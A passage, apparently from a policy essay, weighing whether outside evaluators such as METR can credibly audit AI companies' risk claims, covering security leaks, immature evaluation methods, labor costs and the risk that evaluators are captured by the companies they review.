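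Companies do have reason to be cautious, because secrets could leak from each outside evaluator that receives them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, once through a connection accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A government body could receive the full evidence under legal protection, so that at least one reader would be able to contradict the evaluators.

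**Competence.** Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, questions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* whether there is anything to audit yet. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Cotra would have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists could judge both the evaluators and the companies. This fits METR's disagreements with Anthropic over the risk reports, which were mostly about whether the evidence was good enough. But some claims are ready for an ordinary audit now, such as whether a filter was switched on for the past eleven months.

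Most of the cost is skilled labor rather than computing. At the median price, the 12 successful runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in total, but the network took five months of skilled work and is no longer an adequate test for newer models. A large developer can afford such work, but few people can do it, and a small developer would struggle to hire them. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

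**Capture.** *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a company could not lawfully audit it, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

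METR's published criticism counts against the idea that it just says what Anthropic wants to hear. It called one report inadequately supported and another far from adequate, even though Anthropic held a veto in the second case. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report, but an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, and evaluators who want to keep their access may soften a finding without being asked. The SAFE AI Act would give its evaluators access by law, but the government would still have to recruit them from the same small field, in which many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to.
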